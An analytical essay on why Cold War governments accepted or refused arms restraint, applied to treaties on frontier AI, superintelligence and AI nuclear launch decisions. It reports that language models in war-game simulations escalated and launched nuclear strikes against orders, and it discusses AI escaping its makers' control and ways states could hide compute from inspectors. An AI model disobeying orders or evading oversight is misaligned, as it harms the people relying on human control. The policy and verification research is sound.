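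The scientists believed that the United States had a substitute for the hydrogen bomb and could check a ban from a distance. Officials later used similar arguments for accepting the ban on orbital weapons. But in 1949 those with power over the decision did not all agree that atomic bombs were good enough. The Atomic Energy Commission's members split three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, as their chairman reported to President Harry Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Gordon Dean, in the minority, warned that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He thought the Soviet Union might be deterred from war if it knew that one American bomb could obliterate Moscow. The Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to build the weapon whatever the United States did, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*.

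On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

Lee DuBridge, one of the six scientists who had argued for unconditional renunciation, later became Nixon's science adviser. He gave similar advice about biological weapons in 1969, and Nixon took it. Nixon had much less to fear from a Soviet monopoly because he could respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

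### The seabed

In the 1960s governments began to worry that someone might install nuclear missiles on the ocean floor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Soviet Union proposed on 18 March 1969 to ban all military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore, much as the Antarctic Treaty had done in Antarctica. The American draft, two months later, banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

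The United States considered its seabed systems for tracking submarines essential to its defence and wanted to keep them, but the Soviet draft would have banned them. American negotiators also argued that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation. A launching site for nuclear missiles, by contrast, would be large and hard to hide, and a country would gain little by cheating with only one or two weapons.

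The superpowers' usual positions on inspection were now reversed. The Soviet Union offered to open seabed installations to reciprocal visits, while the Joint Chiefs wanted no inspection clause. The military did not want Soviet experts examining its equipment. Keeny and Halperin told Kissinger in *Seabed Nuclear Arms Control Item for RG Meeting April 25* that the US government might end up "asking for less inspection than the Russians are prepared to accept". The Joint Chiefs opposed any seabed treaty, but their own staff expected the president to overrule them.

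In August the Soviet Union accepted a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction. Smith called this "a substantial move in our direction" in his *Talking Points for Discussion of Seabeds Treaty with Secretary Laird* (1969), and noted that Moscow had given up a strong propaganda advantage. The treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971. It lets parties check one another's compliance with their own means or with help from other states. It does not cover submarines that carry nuclear missiles, as Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* pointed out. The governments gave up fixed launchers on the seabed but kept the submarines, which were more useful because they could move and hide, and the equipment for finding them.

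### What the refused weapons had in common

In each refusal, influential officials expected the weapon or system to do something better than anything else they had. MIRVs could hit more targets, the hydrogen bomb could destroy a larger area, and the seabed equipment could find submarines. Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons fits this pattern. Governments refused despite danger, protest and expert advice, so none of these was enough by itself to bring about restraint.

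This explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a weapon was valuable were that a government kept it. But officials recorded their views before the decisions were made. Wheeler defended the extra targets in June 1969, while the council's staff wrote that October that lethal biological weapons had no clear military use. A counterexample would be a weapon that officials gave up after calling it useful and irreplaceable in their own papers.

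When Nixon signed the 1972 treaty on missile defence, he came fairly close to giving up a weapon he wanted. He had fought for an American system, which survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. The treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, according to the Defense Department's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. But many experts doubted that the defences would work, and missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) made them easier to overwhelm. The United States kept its MIRVs even though the treaty removed most of the original reason for them, which was to get through a large Soviet defence.

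A more serious difficulty is that a different president might have made a different decision about the same weapon. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban in 1968, although the Joint Chiefs opposed one. Garthoff, who worked on the American position, believes Johnson and Rusk would have proposed banning both MIRVs and missile defences if the invasion of Czechoslovakia that August had not prevented the talks. If he is right, the United States was within a few months of offering to give up a weapon its generals badly wanted, and military value alone did not determine whether it kept MIRVs.

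## What conditions made restraint possible?

Johnson might have bargained away MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that Nixon insisted on keeping. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as the United States closed its own. Leaders judged the same weapon differently, so its military value cannot be the whole explanation for whether they gave it up. The decisions of 1949 to 1972 suggest eight conditions that may have helped:

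- Officials expected the weapon to have little military value.
- They had a substitute for it.
- The weapon had a weak constituency inside the government.
- The ban drew a bright line.
- If the rival cheated, the loss would be tolerable.
- Each side could check on the other in a way that both accepted.
- Only a few states had to agree.
- The leader was willing to overrule advisers who wanted the weapon.

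The table applies these conditions to the three restraints and to three weapons the United States refused to give up. The entries are based on American records because most Soviet records are closed. "Disputed" means that senior officials or their advisers disagreed.

| Condition | Antarctica, 1959 | Orbital bombs, 1962–67 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | MIRVs, 1969–70 | Chemical weapons, 1969 |
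|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Substitute | Yes: bases elsewhere | Yes: missiles | Yes: nuclear weapons | Disputed: atomic bombs | Partly: more missiles, at higher cost | Disputed: nuclear weapons |
| Weak constituency | Yes | Partly: the Joint Chiefs objected to a ban | Yes: the Joint Chiefs backed down | No | No | No |
| Bright line | Yes, on nuclear explosions | Mostly: the Soviet orbital missile came close to it | Yes for Nixon's ban on having weapons, no for the treaty | Yes | Yes, for a ban on flight tests | Partly: tear gas blurred it |
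| Tolerable loss if the rival cheats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Acceptable checking | Yes: open inspection | Partly: radar could not identify a warhead | No | Probably: instruments could detect tests | Yes for flight tests, though Nixon demanded inspectors | No |
| Few states that matter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leader willing to overrule advisers | Yes: Eisenhower | Yes: Kennedy | Hardly necessary | No | No | No |

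In all three cases of restraint, military value was low and the loss was tolerable, and neither condition was clearly present in any of the refusals. The strength of the constituency fits the outcomes almost as well. The availability of substitutes was less decisive, since some officials argued that existing atomic bombs could replace the hydrogen bomb and that nuclear weapons could replace gas, but lost both times.

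A clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, good verification and a small number of states explain much less about why governments agreed to restraint. A ban on MIRV flight tests would have had all three, but Nixon did not want it. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no inspectors and a vague test of purpose, and almost any industrial country could make the weapons. These conditions mattered more to whether states complied. There are no known violations in Antarctica, where inspectors can go anywhere, while the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for sixteen years.

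Governments can agree to arms control without inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent provided for no oversight. Governments may still have used spies and satellites to check compliance with these treaties.

Six decisions are too few to show how much each of eight conditions matters, especially when several tend to occur together. For example, a weapon with little military use attracts few defenders, and a rival gains little by building it in secret. The Soviet biological programme helps to separate the conditions. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted a biological programme and nobody with enough power opposed them. Domestic support for the weapon therefore had some effect of its own.

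The role of leaders is harder to isolate. Eisenhower and Kennedy overruled the Joint Chiefs, but Truman and Nixon rejected advice from people who wanted restraint. Political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman. Nixon renounced biological weapons in his first year in office, which fits this explanation, but he refused to ban MIRVs that same year. Rivals do not have to be on good terms either, as an analysis on the defence website War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

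### Why states refuse inspectors

Two rivals who both built fewer weapons could keep the same balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why they so seldom do. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove its rival's fear by letting it inspect whatever it wanted. That answer therefore leaves open why states refuse such inspections.

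In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. The two make a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and receives better terms in return. If the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, the deal can last when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

A state that starts building in secret pays a cost k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. Everyone finds out if it succeeds, and if it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The state can expect W once it is armed and V if the deal collapses. The deal creates a total gain of S by sparing both sides the cost of arming or war, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The less a weapon would add to its owner's power, the smaller W − V is, and the less checking a ban needs.

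Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would gain no head start, because its rival would see the work begin and respond just as it would have without a deal. Until then, both sides would have saved money.

An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An arms agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

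Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service, which was responsible for hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

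Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because it feared that France would discover what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", the British forces' shortage of supplies.

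Better procedures can sometimes make inspections acceptable. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. American officials later suggested intrusive inspection of only one production facility, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

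This reasoning explains the Antarctic inspections well, because a research station contained few other secrets. It also helps explain restraint on orbital bombs, because a few hidden warheads mattered so little that the United States could rely on its own sensors to detect violations. American officials made much the same assumption about hidden biological weapons. Soviet officers evidently expected these weapons to be more useful, and because detection was so unlikely, little deterred the Soviets from cheating.

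MIRVs are harder for Coe and Vaynman to explain. Several of Nixon's advisers thought a ban needed no inspectors, so the danger of inspection should not have prevented one. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. But Nixon wanted a lead in warheads, and Brezhnev would not accept a deal that gave the United States one, as his flat refusal in 1973 showed.

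Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because secret cheating changes the balance more when the other side has none. A total ban is the easiest bright line to understand, but for a powerful weapon it may be the hardest to guarantee. This hardly mattered for orbital bombs, because Kennedy's adviser would have worried only about a hundred or more.

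### When a weapon looks like a civilian machine

How much inspectors need to see, and how much else they would learn, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes two relevant properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. *Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy.

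Arms control is easiest when a technology has few uses and its military versions are easy to tell from its civilian ones. When the two look alike and the technology is used almost everywhere, outsiders need close access to detect cheating, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of traits the "dead zone", where arms control is hardest.

Other combinations leave some room for agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce material for bombs, so a nuclear ban needs inspectors, but nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's forces and industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could make an attack less likely by reassuring Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Ships, by contrast, have many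 uses, but a battleship looks nothing like a freighter, so governments could count battleships from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. They put satellites and orbital weapons before 1970 in the group where arms control was easiest, since spacecraft were few and each had a narrow purpose. By the late 1970s, space technology had moved into the group where arms control was hardest. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. During talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of negotiation between 1978 and 1989 failed.

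The change suggests that the Outer Space Treaty came at a fortunate time, but distinguishability was only part of the reason it succeeded. Vaynman and Volpe cite an American report of 1966 that said a programme of orbital bombs would be extremely hard to hide. This is compatible with Vance's admission a year later that a few bombs might go unnoticed, since he thought so few would not matter.

Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in the "dead zone" for arms control, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there. They regard it as a flawed exception because nobody could verify compliance. Their classification explains that flaw but not why governments signed, which is better explained by the low military value governments expected from biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe fairly object that military value cannot explain why states fail to ban dangerous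 or expensive weapons that both sides would be better off without. But technology cannot explain every failure either. They place long-range missiles among the easiest technologies to control from 1970, yet American and Soviet proposals on MIRVs failed that year.

### Wanting a ban and being able to keep one

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre combine these explanations by separating a ban's desirability from its feasibility. A ban is desirable to the extent that a weapon's "horribleness" outweighs its military value. Horribleness here includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a war. A ban is feasible if the rule is clear, states can obey it, others can tell whether they do, and few states have to agree.

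The table leaves out the ability to comply because it caused little trouble in the three restraints. In wartime it can be decisive. The law once required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which was much harder than keeping a weapon out of Antarctica in peacetime. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and the restraint did not last.

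The two analysts set out the evidence more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. It compares lists of criteria by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important criterion. It also finds that bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the Moon succeeded only because the rule was clear and the weapons had low military value there. Whether a promise is legally binding seems to matter little, because states comply mainly out of fear that others will respond in kind.

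This framework matches the table fairly closely. Banning MIRVs and the hydrogen bomb was feasible, but the decision-makers did not consider it desirable. Banning biological weapons was desirable but hardly feasible, and the Soviet Union broke the resulting treaty. However, value and horribleness have no common unit, so the framework is open to circular reasoning unless officials recorded their views before they decided.

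### Do states ban only what they do not want?

Sceptics of arms control have a simpler explanation. The strategist Colin Gray published *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* in 1992. According to Bauer, who writes about conventional arms, Gray's paradox is that arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when it is possible. In a paper that cites Gray, the American National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". Lee, a defence analyst for British forces radio, wrote that the remaining treaties cover weapons "we don't need", those we don't want, and "the ones we don't want the other guy to have".

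The six decisions support much of this, since the United States gave up nothing that its officials agreed was both useful and irreplaceable. But Lee's last category differs greatly from the other two, because a government may want a weapon and still prefer a world in which neither it nor its rival has one.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Suppose that a weapon is worth G to its owner, and that the rival's weapon does the state harm H. If both have the weapon, the state gets G − H. If neither has it, the state gets 0. If the state keeps a ban that the rival secretly breaks, it suffers H and a further loss L from being without the weapon, perhaps because it cannot reply in kind. When the rival breaks the ban with probability q, the state can expect −q(H + L). It prefers the ban when

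q < (H − G)/(H + L)

For a weapon of little use, with G = 1, H = 5 and L = 1, the limit is 4/6, or 67 per cent, so the state should accept the ban even if the rival is more likely to cheat than not. For a weapon that is valuable and dangerous to be without, with G = 4, H = 5 and L = 15, the limit is 1/20, or 5 per cent, so the state would need to be almost certain that the rival would comply. Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission saw the hydrogen bomb in much this way when he warned of a Soviet monopoly.

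Either change alone makes a ban much harder to accept. If only G rises from 1 to 4, the limit falls from 67 to 17 per cent. If only L rises from 1 to 15, it falls from 67 to 20 per cent. When G is greater than H, no amount of checking will help, because the state prefers both sides to be armed.

The same formula covers unilateral renunciation, where the state has to assume that the rival will keep the weapon (q = 1). Giving it up then makes sense only if G is below −L, meaning that the weapon burdens its owner by more than the owner would lose by being without it. Nixon's officials came close to this view of biological weapons in 1969. The arsenal cost money and lost the United States goodwill, and nuclear deterrence made the loss from being without it small.

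This calculation covers only whether a state would accept a ban, not whether it would be tempted to cheat. In the example of the nearly useless weapon, a state whose rival complied could still gain 1 by secretly building its own. Only the risk of detection and the loss of the deal would discourage it, as in Coe and Vaynman's inequality.

States sometimes give up useful weapons. After 1987 the superpowers eliminated intermediate-range missiles that both had found useful enough to build and deploy, although each side kept longer-range missiles. A government may also accept a limit because it expects its rival to lose more. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and describes how Nixon's government pursued several of them at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

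### Norms, scientists and uncertain value

Another reply to the sceptics is that moral norms restrain states from using weapons that work. CNAS gives the example of poison gas, which forces enemy troops into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. If military value were all that mattered, armies would use gas more often. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, since Germany and Syria used gas against people who could not respond in kind. But the norm also makes the weapon politically damaging to its owner and therefore less valuable, as it did with biological weapons in 1969.

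It is hard to tell how much the test ban of 1963 owed to public pressure and how much to military convenience. In a debate on hypersonic missiles, Gubrud (2015) disputed another contributor's suggestion that governments stopped testing in the atmosphere because they had already perfected their weapons. He believed that worldwide outrage over fallout and the danger of nuclear war forced them to act. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the superpowers could satisfy much of the public and keep developing weapons.

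Scientific advice had its strongest effect where military value was low or unclear. It failed to stop the US hydrogen bomb, for which other officials had a strong argument, but helped to end a biological weapons programme that had no clear purpose. The government had not decided what the biological weapons were for until its 1969 review, which suggests that the advice was more than an excuse to give up weapons it already did not want.

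Governments can often only guess at the value of a new weapon, so the sceptic is also wrong to assume that they know what they want. Some American officials thought that Antarctica and orbit might become militarily important, but the United States accepted both bans anyway. The ban in orbit was less risky because states could leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. Vaynman and Volpe note that such flexible terms can help states to agree when they are unsure how a technology will develop.

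Lamberth and Scharre think uncertainty about a new weapon can help or hinder a ban. A ban may be easier before the armed forces depend on the weapon and officials have careers invested in it, but a government may also keep its options open in case the weapon proves decisive. The chance to ban MIRVs early lasted only until the United States finished flight-testing them. Negotiators can also misjudge what they need to prohibit, as they did in 1899 when they banned gas in projectiles but not in cylinders. Lamberth and Scharre list biological weapons among the successful early bans, which is doubtful because Japan had used them and the United States had an arsenal, so Antarctica and orbit are better examples.

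## Do those conditions hold for advanced AI?

States could restrain artificial intelligence (AI) in at least three ways. They could stop building more capable *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They could keep improving AI but renounce *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, which nobody has built. Or they could rule out only one military use, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

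A rule about nuclear launch would resemble the treaties on Antarctica and orbit, under which governments kept their nuclear weapons but agreed not to put them in certain places. A halt to frontier AI would stop a growing industry, which none of the three treaties attempted. The table applies the eight conditions to each option. "Disputed" means informed people disagree.

| Condition | More capable frontier AI | Superintelligence | AI that decides a nuclear launch |
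|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No | Disputed: it may endanger its own builder | Probably: the main gain is speed |
| Substitute | Partly: existing models and narrow AI | Partly: nuclear weapons for security, nothing for the promised wealth | Yes: human officers, and forces that survive a first strike |
| Weak constituency | No | No | Probably |
| Bright line | Partly: a limit on computing is clear but goes out of date | No: nobody knows which step would cross it | Mostly: AI advice blurs it |
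| Tolerable loss if the rival cheats | Disputed | Disputed | Mostly: copying the rival would not help |
| Acceptable checking | Partly: chips and large sites, but not algorithms | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| Few states that matter | Yes, for now | Yes, for now | Yes: the nuclear powers |
| Leader willing to overrule advisers | Uncertain | Uncertain | Perhaps unnecessary |

### Military and commercial value

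Unlike a bomb in orbit, AI has both military and civilian customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who have studied dual-use technology in earlier weapons, apply that work to AI in their essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which improved almost everything it was used for. The software that plans a company's deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of drones.

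Investment in advanced AI is already enormous, whereas American orbital bombs never got beyond plans on paper. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. In 2025 an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, cost about $31,000. At that price, the world's stock would be worth about $630 billion, though this is only a rough estimate because chip prices vary.

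*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a strong form of the objection from usefulness. It compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI in the worst position on all of them. It argues that AI has extreme economic and military value, that civilian and military research are the same work, and that nobody can observe software from outside. A company ordered to stop military research could call the same research civilian.

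That comparison makes the older cases look easier than they were. It treats biological weapons facilities as observable, although Western intelligence learned little about the Soviet programme for most of the 1970s. It also understates how much of AI development is visible, since chips and data centres are physical. But the point about value is sound, because none of the three restraints required a government to give up a profitable industry.

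The main reply is that a technology loses its value if it endangers whoever builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, bases its draft treaty on this argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read a goal in those numbers or insert one by hand. A system far more capable than humans might pursue aims its makers never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. According to the paper, many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. On this view, superintelligence would be no more useful to the country that won a race to build it than to the one that lost. *The Manhattan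 Trap* (2025) calls such a race "self-defeating" in its title.

The history of biological weapons gives some support to this reply. Doubts about whether they could be controlled were one reason the United States gave them up in 1969, though a smaller one than the lack of a clear use for them, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme anyway. The danger a weapon poses to its owner encourages restraint only if the people in charge believe the danger is real.

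Two governments could agree on everything except the chance of losing control of a superintelligence and still reach opposite decisions about building one. Suppose, as an invented example, that both value a superintelligence they control at 1 and one they lose control of at −9. Building has an expected value of 0.8 for a government that puts the chance of losing control at 2 per cent, and −1 for a government that puts it at 20 per cent. The break-even point is 10 per cent. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway would face the danger in either case, and might prefer its own engineers to build it first.

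The argument also applies better to superintelligence than to the next frontier model, which will probably be more useful than dangerous to its owner. Nobody knows at what level of capability that would change. Someone who accepts the danger may still doubt the remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired MIRI's draft. It finds that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for a treaty as the best way to prevent the catastrophe, or for governments' need for one now.

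The military case for letting AI decide a nuclear launch is much weaker. The main advantage would be speed when an attack seems to be under way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to help commanders interpret information and also aims to connect nuclear command and control. Helping an officer read a radar picture is different from deciding whether to launch. The paper also cites simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in a 2024 experiment tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a later study of twelve found that models could launch nuclear strikes against orders. Although these were games with general-purpose models that are now old, and so are weak evidence about a system built for the job, no general would want a launch system that might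 ignore orders.

### Who would defend the technology?

In 1969 only the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the biological arsenal, and they backed down within weeks. Frontier AI has much stronger backing. Developers, chipmakers, cloud companies, their investors and the businesses that use AI all gain from it, and several defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies.

Superintelligence does not exist, but it already has supporters. Many laboratories openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at every mental task. Orbital bombs also had early supporters, but they were Air Force generals whom the deputy secretary of defense could overrule. To stop a private company from pursuing superintelligence, a government would need to pass a law and defend it in court and at elections.

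However, the companies do not all want the same thing. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Vaynman and Volpe think that companies could profit from some rules. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would require military AI to use separate hardware, digital watermarks or special safety procedures, so that outsiders could tell it from civilian AI. Firms that joined might win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. These benefits would give them a reason to accept rules on military use, but not to stop selling better models.

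A ban on AI launch decisions would threaten very little business. Contractors that sell faster command systems might prefer no restriction, but they could still sell almost everything except software that makes the final decision.

### What could replace the AI given up?

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow narrow AI for tasks such as driving cars. For many users, these would substitute for more advanced AI. A hospital that uses today's models to summarise records would keep that service but lose future improvements.

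Existing AI models are a poorer substitute for more advanced ones when states are competing. Nuclear missiles could replace orbital bombs whatever the Soviet Union did, but an air force with last year's AI is secure only if its rival's AI has stopped improving too. A country that stopped improving its AI while its rivals continued would be taking a much larger risk than the United States took in giving up orbital bombs.

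No other technology offers the scientific and economic gains people expect from superintelligence. But nuclear weapons may already provide much of the security a government might want from superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that North Korea is poor and much smaller than its enemies, yet its nuclear forces protect it from invasion. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would have similar protection if some of its weapons could survive a first strike.

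Nuclear forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines, are the best alternative to having AI make fast launch decisions. A government that knows its submarines will survive has less reason to launch within minutes of an alarm, so it can leave the decision to people.

### Where could a treaty draw the line?

"No nuclear weapons in orbit" is a clear limit because the number allowed is zero. AI has no obvious equivalent. Most proposals base the limit on *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to produce a model. Under MIRI's draft, training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

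An inspector could apply such a rule, but the number is a guess. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set an upper limit, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Even if governments agreed on a number, it would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what had once taken 81 times as much computing. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by letting it calculate for longer before it answers.

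Limits on capabilities would target what people fear more directly. For example, a treaty might prohibit any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. But developers can test for this only after they have at least partly trained the model, and by then the dangerous system may exist. The tests might also measure the wrong thing. Inspectors checking the 1987 missile treaty had a sensor that could recognise banned missiles, but no instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is.

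A ban on automated AI research would address the possibility that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. But engineers already use AI to write code, and an inspector would have to decide when that use becomes automated research. Peaceful nuclear explosions posed much the same problem in the Antarctic negotiations.

A ban on developing superintelligence would be clear but might take effect too late, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means" and, in the same article, prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards it. This broader prohibition could take effect in time, but lawyers could argue about it for years.

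The clearest rule would be that only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but even this rule has unclear cases. An officer with four minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would formally make the decision but have little chance to question the recommendation.

### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how much of this an outsider could detect, measuring each site by the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power:

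| Size of site, in H100 chips | Power | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

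A government could make a secret site harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide a site at the top of that range under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Disguising it as an ordinary factory would be easier.

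Sales records help narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, and a high one, since it is ten times the size of the undersea site.

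New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to track chips instead of data centres. Over 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, according to a 2024 estimate, and some centres run classified government networks that no state would open to foreigners.

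Once inspectors have found the chips, they also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

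Inspectors could check a training run that a company has declared by repeating parts of it on a separate, trusted computer and comparing the results. They could then use readings from power sensors to estimate how much computing the whole data centre did, and compare this with the total the company declared. A gap might mean that the company was hiding another run.

Baker and colleagues think all six methods could eventually work, and that each could provide evidence independently of the others. But in 2025 engineers had not yet built or properly tested much of the technology, and a determined state could probably evade the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes disloyalty severely.

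### What inspectors would miss

A treaty can restrict computing clusters much smaller than those that satellites can find. If an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty in less than 12 days, and 16 would take about two years. This helps explain why the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Governments would have to enforce that rule mainly through records and informants.

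Falling computing needs would make the problem worse. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a task that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,000 two years from now and 100 four years from now. A project visible from space today could then fit in a shipping container.

MIRI therefore wants to restrict research that makes training more efficient, but this research is even harder to observe than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less than the computing power of eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small in the world.

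There are some reasons to be less pessimistic. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips, and they also need rare skills. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He lists 28 ways to check on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, permanent auditors inside companies and AI systems that screen new code. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

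Automation weakens the case for monitoring people, because a secret laboratory staffed by AI systems would have few employees who could defect, as Vladimir Pasechnik did from the Soviet biological programme. Scher notes that constant monitoring would be easier to justify for software than for scientists, but inspectors would have to find the software first.

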